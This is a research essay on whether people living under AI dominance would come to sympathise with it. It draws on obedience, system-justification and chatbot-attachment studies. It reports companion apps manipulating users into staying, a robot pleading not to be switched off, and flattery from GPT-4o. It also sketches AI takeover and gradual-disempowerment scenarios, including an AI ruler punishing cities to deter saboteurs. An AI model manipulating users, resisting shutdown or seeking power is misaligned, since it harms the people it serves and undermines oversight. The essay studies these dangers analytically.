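Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tried to explain why people sometimes accept a restriction and sometimes rebel against it. They thought it depended on whether the restriction was certain to take effect. In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts believed lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely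 take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

Students who thought the law lowering speed limits was certain liked the lower limits more than the control group did, while those who thought it was only likely liked them less. Among students who drove often, the two effects were about equally large (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40, where zero means no difference). Students who rarely drove showed neither effect. This suggests that people adjust their opinions only when a restriction affects them.

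The students might instead have inferred that a law sure to pass was a good one, because it seemed to have no opponents. The second study tested this by telling 258 Americans about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If people were only inferring that the law was good, their reactions should have been the same for either country.

People who read that the ban was certain in the United States cared less about using a phone while driving than those who read that it was certain in India. When the ban was uncertain, the Americans it might affect cared more. It made little difference whether the chance that officials would reject the ban was "quite small" or reasonable, so even a slim hope of keeping a freedom seemed enough for people to resent losing it.

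The evidence for this is moderately strong. The overall pattern in the second study is unlikely to be chance, but each of its eight groups had only about 32 people. The article also gives three degrees of freedom for several comparisons between two groups, which would normally have one. If the degrees of freedom are wrong but the test statistics are correct, the difference between the certain ban and the control group would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both restrictions also had an obvious benefit, since they would make driving safer. Laurin and colleagues acknowledge that some restrictions, such as a sudden law requiring the state to arrange all marriages, may be too abhorrent for people to accept even when the restrictions are certain.

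These results don't explain the Stockholm siege very well. The hostages were friendly with the robbers by the second day, when they still hoped the police would let everyone drive away. If a small chance of freedom produces resentment, they should have resented the robbers most at that point. They did resent the police, who were blocking their way out, but that is a different explanation of their conduct from accepting the inevitable.

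These findings may fit long-lasting regimes better. With the Middle Eastern uprisings of 2011 in mind, Laurin and colleagues suggest that citizens justify a government that seems permanent, then turn against it after seeing similar governments fall. But Kuran's explanation of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, that people had hidden their opposition all along, would fit such revolts equally well.

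Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. An exhausted prisoner might therefore accept more than a rested one. It is less clear how this fits with the 2012 experiments, whose participants read directly about the restriction and still accepted it when it was certain.

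Laurin later examined real changes in three field studies, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). They covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. People already knew each change was coming, and Laurin compared their attitudes shortly before and shortly after it took effect. She preregistered one of the studies, setting out her plans publicly before collecting the data.

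Attitudes became more favourable once the change was in force. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* quotes Laurin's explanation that people "immediately start to find ways of twisting our perceptions" to feel better. This is fairly convincing for the inauguration, because Trump had hardly had time to do anything as president that could change opinions. The bottle ban is harder to interpret, since residents may have learned from experience that living without bottled water was less trouble than they had feared.

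The size of the shift also varies between issues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage. Neither example comes from an experiment, and many other things affect public opinion over a year.

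### Feeling powerless

A person may be free to leave a job but unable to afford to. *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies of such dependence. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. In a second study, people who felt more powerless in general tended to see the economic system as more legitimate.

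Neither correlation shows that dependence caused the approval, since someone with a fair boss may stay in a job for years and come to rely on it. The next two studies were experiments. Prompting people to feel powerless made them justify the social system more, even when they read explanations of race, class and gender inequality that criticised the system. In the fifth study, feeling powerless led people to see government authorities as more legitimate.

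The supervisor study is the most relevant to captives because it concerns a particular person with power. Drawing on the work, Robb Willer, one of the researchers, advises managers in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) to give employees more power to get accurate feedback about pay and working conditions. His advice makes the study harder to interpret, because it makes most sense if some dependent workers are hiding their complaints. A worker who thinks her boss is fair and one who is afraid to complain could give the same answer on a survey.

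A Japanese team repeated part of this research and did not get the same result. In *A sense of power and system justification*, Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019) gave 91 students questionnaires about how much influence they had over people around them and how fair Japanese society was. The correlation between the two was 0.083, too close to zero to mean much, and in the opposite direction to the prediction. When they scored feelings of power and powerlessness separately, students who scored higher on either one tended to approve more of the system.

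In a later experiment, 53 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. On a six-point scale of system justification, the powerless group averaged 3.47 and the powerful group 3.42. The writing task did affect the students' emotions, so the similar scores were not simply due to the task having no effect.

This is weak evidence against the original claim. An experiment with 53 people would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not. There was also no neutral group, so an equal rise in approval from both tasks would have gone undetected. The fairness questionnaire was not very reliable, and the students in the first study answered about their influence over friends, family and co-workers, which may have little to do with feeling powerless against a state. The original claim has some experimental support but no strong independent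 confirmation here.

### Do disadvantaged people defend the system more?

System justification theorists also predicted that disadvantaged people will sometimes defend a system more than those who benefit from it. They reasoned that a poor person who wants to believe in the system feels a conflict because that system is keeping her poor, and that justifying it strongly would reduce her discomfort. Jost and colleagues supported this in 2003 with American survey data in which people on low incomes were more likely than richer people to think that large pay differences were legitimate and encouraged effort.

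Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the prediction that people of lower status usually see their social systems as more legitimate than people of higher status do. He used much more data, with 151,794 respondents from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average across years and countries, the effect was most often practically zero or in the opposite direction.

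Brandt also tested whether the effect depended on a place's level of inequality or civil liberties. The evidence was weak, absent or contrary to the theory. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists Brandt's study as the only replication of the 2003 research and marks it as failed. His study was a broad test of the claim, not an exact replication, because he used different surveys and measures.

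A New Zealand survey of 6,162 people had more mixed results. Asian and Pacific respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they did not justify the political system as a whole more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it the least. So the effect may occur for some groups and some questions without being a general rule.

Even people who agree with a system's ideals may not accept the system as it is. Zimmerman and Reyna (2013), in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance*, found that people endorsed ideals more to promote the society they wanted than to defend the one they had. For example, a poor American who agrees that hard work should lead to success may be complaining that it doesn't. In their studies, low-status people were more likely to see a gap between the system's goals and its results, and to want policies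 to reduce inequality.

Brandt's findings are strong evidence against the claim that disadvantage itself makes people loyal. They are weaker evidence against the claim about inescapability, because rich and poor citizens may be equally unable to leave their country. A survey comparing the two groups can't show how either group's approval would change if the border opened.

### The social-identity explanation

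Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears agree that disadvantaged people sometimes support an unequal system, but doubt that a special motive drives this support. In *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* (2018), they argue that the evidence for that motive is mixed and that people's attachment to groups can explain the same behaviour.

A poor woman may be proud of her country and defend its institutions because criticism of them feels like criticism of a group she belongs to. She may also support the system because she hopes her own group will do better within it. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2023), in *Further evidence that system justification amongst the disadvantaged is positively related*, report that disadvantaged people who identified more with the larger group also justified the system more. The social-identity explanation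 predicts this, although people who already approve of their country's system may find it easier to feel part of the country.

Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, set out several explanations of system justification that don't require a separate motive. Jost and colleagues (2023) objected that most of these explanations assume people already see the system as legitimate and stable, which is what needs explaining. They also thought the model was fatalistic because, in their view, it implied that disadvantaged people would be wrong to protest against social reality. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *Social identity explanations of system justification*, replied that their model combines general psychological processes with particular historical and political circumstances.

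Jost's first objection works well against some versions of the model. If people defend a system because they expect it to treat their group better in future, they must already have some confidence in it. The objection works less well against explanations based on national pride, because a person can be proud of her country while knowing that it treats her badly.

The two accounts have different implications for captives. If people have a general motive to justify what they can't escape, a prisoner might come to approve of a prison run by strangers. On the social-identity account, she would need to feel that she and her captors belonged to the same group. When Birgitta Lundblad explained why she had not run from the bank, she said she "was part of a group", but it isn't clear whether she meant the other hostages or everyone in the vault.

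### Approval of a system and sympathy for a captor

Most of these experiments measure approval of institutions or rules. In the questionnaire that Morinaga and colleagues used, people say whether they agree that society is fair and that Japan's political system works. The questions in the driving studies are about speed limits and phones. Someone could score high on any of these measures without feeling warmth towards any politician or police officer.

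Conversely, Amanda Lindhout felt compassion for one of her captors in Somalia while believing that what he was doing to her was wrong. A scale of system justification would have measured her opposition to her captivity but not her compassion.

Stevens and Fiske's trials come closest to measuring feelings about a powerful person, but their participants faced an evaluation rather than a threat. Research on Trump's inauguration also concerned a person, but people can view a presidency more favourably without caring what happens to the president.

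Because the stakes were low, students answering an online questionnaire about speed limits had little reason to fear the government's reaction. Their approval was probably not feigned in the way approval of a dictatorship can be. But the studies did not test whether people who had accepted a restriction still approved of it after it was lifted. Applying Kelman's distinction between identification and internalization requires that evidence, because without it a lasting conversion would look the same as an opinion that disappears as soon as there is a way out.

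## How people respond to AI systems that influence or direct them now

Nobody yet lives under AI dominance, so no study can show how people would feel about an AI system they could not refuse or switch off. But people already take orders from software that controls their pay, ask chatbots to make personal decisions for them, and grieve when a company withdraws a model. The app that can end a driver's income and the chatbot a user calls a friend are different systems, so how people respond to one is weak evidence of how they respond to the other.

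### Workers who take orders from software

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber use software to do much of a manager's job. It offers passengers to drivers and records how many offers each driver accepts and how passengers rate the rides. For *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 drivers for Uber and its rival Lyft. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride, and those who turned down too many could lose access to the app. They mostly complied with what the software could measure, but they also found ways around it. To rest without losing an hourly bonus, some parked among other drivers' cars, where the app was unlikely to offer them a ride.

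Other workers like the arrangement. Lindsey Cameron studied ride-hailing for seven years for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), and many drivers told her they enjoyed the work and felt they had choices. Some followed the app's suggestions, while others fed it misleading information to get better rides. Both groups felt skilful and worked hard in ways that served the company. Cameron argues that frequent small choices distracted drivers from the job's more serious faults. But drivers who hated the app had probably quit, which would make approval look more common than it is. A driver can also enjoy outwitting an app without being on the company's side.

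The strongest evidence that people approve of being directed by AI comes from a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse in China. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022), some workers received their tasks from an algorithm and others from a person. Those in the algorithm group thought the process fairer and worked over 15 per cent faster. One plausible reason is that a human supervisor can have favourites. These workers approved of a procedure, which is different from feeling loyal to whoever runs it.

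*Dependence and Precarity in the Platform Economy*, a 2020 interview study by the sociologist Juliet Schor and colleagues, found that workers who relied on a platform for their basic living expenses were less satisfied than those who used it to top up another income. If people justify whatever they depend on, as van der Toorn and colleagues suggested, the drivers and couriers with the fewest alternatives should be the most approving. Satisfaction is not quite the same as thinking an authority legitimate, but the finding still fits the theory poorly.

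### Orders from a robot

Obedience experiments study how people respond to orders when pay is not a factor. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked people to do the tedious work of renaming computer files by hand, in increasingly large batches. When participants wanted to stop, either a man in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people directed by the man kept going for the full 80 minutes. Many of those directed by the robot argued with it, and some wondered whether it was broken, but 6 of the 13 still kept going for the full time.

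In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a humanoid robot as the authority in a version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, where an authority orders participants to give another person what they believe are electric shocks. Ninety per cent of participants pressed all ten buttons.

People who follow a robot's orders in a laboratory may be showing ordinary obedience to the scientists who run the study. Researchers had recruited these participants, who could reasonably assume that someone at the university had approved the robot's requests.

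People also follow robots that make no demands. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke while a robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants followed it instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, although half had just seen it perform badly as a guide. They seem to have trusted it as a source of information they lacked, and would presumably have stopped trusting it if they had learned that it was wrong. None of these experiments tested whether anyone came to feel warmly towards the robot giving directions.

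### Handing judgement to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people who were giving up their judgement to Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead researchers worked. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers did not have to read private messages.

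Three of the scales relate directly to deference and attachment. The table gives their approximate rates, from Anthropic's published summary of the research, and the researchers' examples of severe cases.

| Scale | Mild | Severe | What a severe case might sound like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 3,900 | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,200 | "I don't know who I am without you" |
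| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 2,500 | "I can't get through my day without you" |

These rates are per conversation, and one person may have had many of the conversations. The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, they would mean about 26,000 conversations a day with severe authority projection and 83,000 with severe attachment.

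The figure for authority projection needs caution. Moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about 1 in 8,500, which is odd for a scale that is supposed to run smoothly from weak to strong. According to the summaries, some users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions were role-playing. The raters also flagged conversations in which the user made Claude call him master. These cases may explain the odd result, and they mean the true rate of sincere submission is probably lower than the figure. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could have missed people who defer a little more each month.

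Users' attachment looks more sincere. In one large group of severe cases, users had given Claude the role of boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse, with anniversary dates and a shared history. Over half described the relationship as real, and some kept "memory files" to keep the same character from one conversation to the next. Across the moderate and severe cases, users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner.

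Nobody forced these people to defer to Claude. They asked "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the reply. Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product, but the examples support it. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that put their judgement at risk than to conversations in general.

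Users who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude sometimes came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Those who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such adopted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Among conversations that carried at least a moderate risk, signs of real harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment may not be the cause, since someone in a crisis may be both lonelier and easier to convince.

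CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports a case involving a different chatbot, ChatGPT. Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with someone called Aven, and was upset when Aven never came. She had gone because she believed the meeting would happen, not because she was afraid to stay home. A chatbot that seems knowledgeable could change a user's beliefs as the credible speaker did in Kelman's experiment, without having any power over the user.

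### Preferring AI to politicians

People sometimes tell pollsters that they would hand public decisions over to AI too. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI system with access to the public's data. Fifty-one per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of British respondents and 60 per cent of those in the United States were opposed.

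The survey question combined two proposals, and the first, reducing the size of parliament, is popular on its own. About 70 per cent of Italian voters supported such a cut in a September 2020 referendum that did not involve AI. Someone who dislikes politicians could support the combined proposal without having a high opinion of AI. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few respondents had talked to a capable AI system. Its results are better evidence that people are unhappy with parliaments than that they want to obey AI.

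### The protests over GPT-4o

The largest public display of attachment to an AI system so far involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and made the default model in ChatGPT. Many users found it warm and attentive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, and it later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, the model's successor.

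On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did not reverse that decision. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) quotes users who wrote that the company had "erased" their AI friends.

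Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the 2025 protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user wrote that a companion called Rui existed only in GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares English and Japanese comments, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart".

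A much larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers both protests. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. About 23,000 of the posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason, in 37 per cent of them, was trust or a continuing relationship. The model's style and the quality of its answers came next, at 31 per cent, and 29 per cent objected that OpenAI had ignored users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons.

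*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) oversimplifies when it suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss." In 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason, Wu found users complaining that nothing else could properly replace the model. A novelist whose working methods no longer function has a practical grievance, even if she is also sad.

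Neither study shows how common such attachment is. The posts that Lai read came from only 381 accounts, and the 61,846 posts in the larger collection came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each. People who were indifferent to the change had no reason to use the hashtag. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although only paying customers could choose it by then.

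The users were angry at the company, and their anger seems to have been strongest where they felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them. Lai found that 52 per cent of posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed" also demanded rights or fair treatment, against about 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. The first figure comes from just 31 posts, and complaints about force overlap with complaints about rights. Still, the pattern fits Brehm's theory of reactance. Posts that complained of lost choice were not clearly more likely to express love for the model.

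The second protest fits less well with the finding that people accept a restriction once they are certain of it. The number of posts rose sharply after OpenAI gave a firm date for the retirement. Posting peaked around the day the model disappeared and declined only gradually. But users had already made the company change its mind once, so many may not have believed the decision was final. They may have posted less later because they accepted the decision, or just because they were exhausted.

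Many of these users were sincere by the tests for telling compliance from sympathy. They defended the model without being asked and kept doing so after it had gone. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the considerable trouble some of them went to. But GPT-4o had never held power over them in the way a captor does, so their case shows that people can become strongly attached to an AI system without any threat, but not what a threat would add. One researcher quoted in the debate still saw a safety problem, since a model that is very good at emotional rapport may lead its users to oppose its retirement.

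### The AI as captive and the company as captor

In the bank vault in Stockholm, the hostages worried about what the police would do to the gunmen. Some devoted chatbot users assign the roles differently and describe the AI as the prisoner, the company as its captor, and themselves as the rescuers.

In September 2025 CNN reported on a man from upstate New York, whom it called James, who became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. He spent nearly $1,000 on computer equipment in his basement to "free the digital God from its prison". He later realised he had been deluded. That year *The Guardian* also reported on the United Foundation of AI Rights, a campaign group that a Texas businessman had founded after long conversations with a chatbot he called Maya. One of the group's aims was to protect AI systems from deletion and "forced obedience".

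*The New York Times* reported in June 2025 on a 35-year-old Florida man with serious mental illness who had fallen in love with a character called Juliet while using ChatGPT. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her and talked of taking revenge on the company. When his father called the police for help, the man charged at the officers with a knife and they shot and killed him.

It is not clear how many users think this way. Sharma and colleagues list "AI consciousness and corporate abuse" among the false beliefs that some Claude users had taken up, but give no separate figure for it. Neither of the two studies of #keep4o counted posts that described the model as a prisoner. Users did plead with OpenAI not to "kill" it, and one compared the company to a "tyrant parent" snatching away a child's plate, though the mistreated child in that comparison is the customer. In its *#keep4o Community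 Press Release* (2026), the movement accuses OpenAI of "the unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset", which describes the model more as valuable property than as a captive in need of rescue.

An experiment in Germany shows that a seemingly helpless machine can sway people. For *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann and colleagues asked people to turn off a small robot after working with it. With 43 of them, the robot begged to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and some said they felt sorry for it. The others took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea.

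Sympathy for a captive is common and needs no special explanation. It differs from Stockholm syndrome because the person receiving it appears weak. These users may well have been wrong about ChatGPT, but they were not siding with someone who could hurt them. They were hostile to the company, which was the party with power.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots pressure their users. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, exchanging a few messages with a companion and then saying goodbye.

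On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies tried to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you"), and others hinted at something worth staying for. About one in eight of the manipulative replies described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, never did any of this.

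The researchers then tested the same replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Some received an ordinary farewell, and the rest one of five manipulative ones. Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages after an ordinary farewell, 3.6 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and 1.6 after a message in which Jessie grabbed their arm and told them they were not going.

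The chatbot's hint that it had more to say made people curious, while its coercive and needy replies made them angry. The angrier people wrote more but didn't stay any longer, apparently because they were telling the chatbot off. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed or wrote more, and guilt did not explain the extra messages either. The experiment did not directly measure affection. But in a later study of 1,137 people, those who saw the arm-grabbing message rated their intention to stop using such an app at 74 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for those who saw a neutral message.

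De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, and in 43 per cent the user replied courteously. Courteous replies were just as common after the arm-grabbing message. One participant, whose chatbot complained of being abandoned, answered, "You take care of yourself too." Ordinary manners explain these replies well enough. They would look like appeasement to an observer, but nobody was in danger and three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. If people are courteous even to a program that has just told them they can't go, a hostage's courtesy to a gunman is not much evidence of what she feels about him.

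These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most. In another experiment, people who had chatted for 5 minutes responded to a message hinting at something more the same way as those who had chatted for 15, but neither group had months of shared history. Someone who thinks of a companion as a spouse might feel guilty rather than irritated, as these participants did. Sending a single manipulative message also could not test traumatic bonding theory.

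### Politeness in case AI takes over

Some people say they are polite to chatbots in case AI systems become powerful and remember how people treated them. The usual source for this is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people in the United States and Britain by Future, which publishes TechRadar. Among the Americans, 67 per cent said they were polite to AI. Fifty-five per cent said they did so because it was the right thing to do, and 12 per cent because they feared a future uprising. Those who gave fear as their reason were about 18 per cent of the Americans who said they were polite.

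It is unclear how many of the 12 per cent were serious, because a robot uprising is a familiar joke and some people will choose it from a list of answers because they find it funny. Future publishes technology magazines, and this was a light-hearted poll, not an attempt to measure fear. A better survey would first ask people to explain in their own words why they said "please", then ask whether they expected an AI system ever to have power over them.

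If some of the answers were serious, those users are appeasing the chatbot in advance. They are pleasant to it now, when it can't hurt them yet, because they hope it will be lenient later. They don't have to like it or want it to gain power, and they might be glad to see someone switch it off. Far more people say "thank you" out of habit or kindness, which isn't appeasement.

### "Technological Stockholm syndrome"

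Commentators have begun to apply the term "Stockholm syndrome" to people's relations with technology in general. *Technological Stockholm Syndrome* (2025), an interview with Hamilton Mann, an executive at the French technology and defence company Thales, uses it to describe people who form emotional bonds with technology that weaken their autonomy and critical thinking. Mann thinks they may give up their own values and habits for those the technology imposes, and that people who consider themselves savvy may be especially susceptible.

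Relying too much on a tool is a real problem, and some Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues did so to a severe degree. One kind of user asked whether to shower or eat first. But this dependence differs from Stockholm syndrome. Someone who can't write an email without a chatbot faces no threat to her life and has no rescuer to resent, and most users could close the app. People can also depend on a tool without feeling affection for it, as when a commuter is lost without a navigation app but dislikes using it.

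## Whether people under AI dominance would come to sympathise with it

A driver who dislikes an app can delete it, and a user who quarrels with a chatbot can close the window. Under AI dominance, AI systems would hold power over people that those people could not realistically refuse, escape or reverse. The argument that something like Stockholm syndrome would then appear on a large scale has three premises and a conclusion:

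1. Some captives come to sympathise sincerely with their captors.
2. Threat, lack of exit, isolation, dependence and occasional kindness produce this sympathy.
3. AI dominance would reproduce those conditions.
4. So many people under AI dominance would move from complying with it to sympathising with it.

"Many" could mean a large number of people or a large share of the population. The world has more than eight billion people, so a reaction that affected one in a thousand would produce over eight million sympathisers, which would be enough to matter but a tiny share of the population. For a large share to sympathise, the conditions would have to produce sympathy in most of the people exposed to them, and that does not follow from the first premise.

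### Whether the sympathy is real

Rebecca Bailey and Jaycee Dugard would dispute the first premise, because they think outsiders mistake captives' appeasement for affection. If they are right about every captive, people ruled by an AI could be expected to flatter it but not to feel any real goodwill towards it.

They are probably right about many captives but not all. Amanda Lindhout kept her compassion for one of her captors to herself, so it can't have been a way of calming him. Nearly a third of the people abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army said after they got away that they had at some time felt allegiance to the group or its leader. The first premise is therefore true, though modest. It also concerns sympathy, which doesn't require agreement. Someone could feel sincere good will towards an AI ruler and still think it should not be in charge.

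### What produces it

The second premise is weaker, because nobody has compared captives who faced all five conditions with similar captives who faced only some. EBSCO gives a different list of circumstances that make the syndrome more likely: the captor does not harm the captive, the siege lasts a long time, and the two have prolonged and highly emotional contact. On this list, cruelty makes sympathy less likely. The list is also open to doubt, since the passengers' sympathies after the TWA hijacking depended on how the hijackers had treated them, not on how long they had been on the plane.

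The evidence for the five conditions is uneven. Threat on its own seems to produce obedience that ends when the threat does, as in the Ukrainian districts that had suffered most in the famine. In experiments, people thought better of a restriction when they had no way out of it, but the restrictions were mild. Some evidence for isolation comes from Western civilians in Chinese prisons, some of whom came closer to conversion than the soldiers in Korea, who usually had each other. Dependence may even reduce sympathy, since people who lived off platform work were less satisfied with it than those who used it to top up another income. The evidence for kindness is the strongest, but people also like those who treat them well in ordinary life.

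Someone who accepts the second premise could reply that threat changes what counts as kindness. Sven Säfström was grateful to Olsson for saying he would shoot him only in the leg, and nobody would feel grateful for that outside a siege. The reply is plausible, and it suggests a version of the premise that the evidence can support. People who can't leave sometimes grow fond of a captor who deals with them personally and treats them better than they feared, especially if they have nobody else to talk to.

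### Three kinds of AI dominance

Whether AI dominance would create those circumstances would depend on how the AI ruled. The table compares three possibilities, although a real case could combine them or shift between them.

| Condition | Rule by open threat | Rule by care and dependence | Rule through human officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Constant and obvious | Absent or out of sight | Comes from police and courts |
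| Way out | None | None, but few people look for one | None, though voters may replace officials |
| Isolation | Only if the AI keeps people apart | Grows as AI companions replace friends | Low for most people |
| Dependence | For survival | For almost everything | For decisions, mostly unseen |
| Kindness | Rare | Constant | People credit it to officials or to the system |
| Likeliest state | Compliance and appeasement | Sympathy for particular AI systems | Compliance among the public, identification among some officials |

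### Rule by open threat

An AI that ruled by open threat would have power over people, as Olsson did with his gun, but would show little of the kindness that made the hostages like him. Scott argues that people who know they are being watched and fear punishment tend to resist quietly, such as by working slowly or pretending to comply. An AI that measured everyone's work would leave less room for these methods. But people would have the same reasons to hide what they thought, and most would probably comply without coming to sympathise with the AI.

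Children might be an exception. Allegiance was more common among captives of the Lord's Resistance Army who were taken young, and a child born under an AI ruler would have no memory of life before it. The AI could also reward informers with privileges that they would lose if it fell.

Under this kind of rule, people might also turn against those trying to free them. Suppose the AI answered every act of sabotage by cutting off a city's water. Residents would have good reason to beg the saboteurs to stop, and some might report them. They would be acting out of realistic fear, much like Kristin Enmark's fear that a police assault would get her killed. An outsider could easily mistake this for the hostility to rescuers in Ochberg's definition of Stockholm syndrome.

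### Rule by care and dependence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI system threatening them or trying to seize power. They start by claiming that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but they think the systems' need for human workers, taxpayers and soldiers matters more. For example, a government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools even if its leaders don't care about the poor.

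If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, businesses and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some states funded by oil. Having lost their economic power, people would then find it harder to defend their political power. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and might even end in human extinction.

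The early stages, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, could be pleasant. People might be richer than they are now and enjoy less crime and better public services, while having less and less say in decisions. AI systems could also offer affection and patience that many people can't easily get from one another. In the more extreme stage, absolute disempowerment, people might struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

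*Gradual Disempowerment* is an argument about incentives, not a forecast with probabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause in that progress would give people time to notice what they were losing.

Of the three kinds of rule, this one would probably produce the most warmth. People already grieve for chatbots that never had power over them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people may withdraw from human relationships into ones with AI, which would isolate them without physical confinement. But captivity would explain little of this warmth. A woman who loves an AI companion because it listens to her would probably love it in a free society too, and she may not realise that she is a captive.

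In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) applies Philip Pettit's theory of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. By this definition, even a kind owner dominates a pet. Sparrow thinks people would have a strong incentive to pander to a friendly superintelligence, as dogs and cats work to please their owners, and might live in fear that the AI would stop treating them well.

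Pandering of this kind is appeasement, so Sparrow's prediction is an alternative to the prediction of sympathy. Which came true would depend on how often people thought about the AI's power. If the AI had never hurt anyone they knew, many might hardly think about its power, and their warmth would be sincere. One frightening incident could change that, and it would then be much harder to tell whether people were friendly out of affection or caution.

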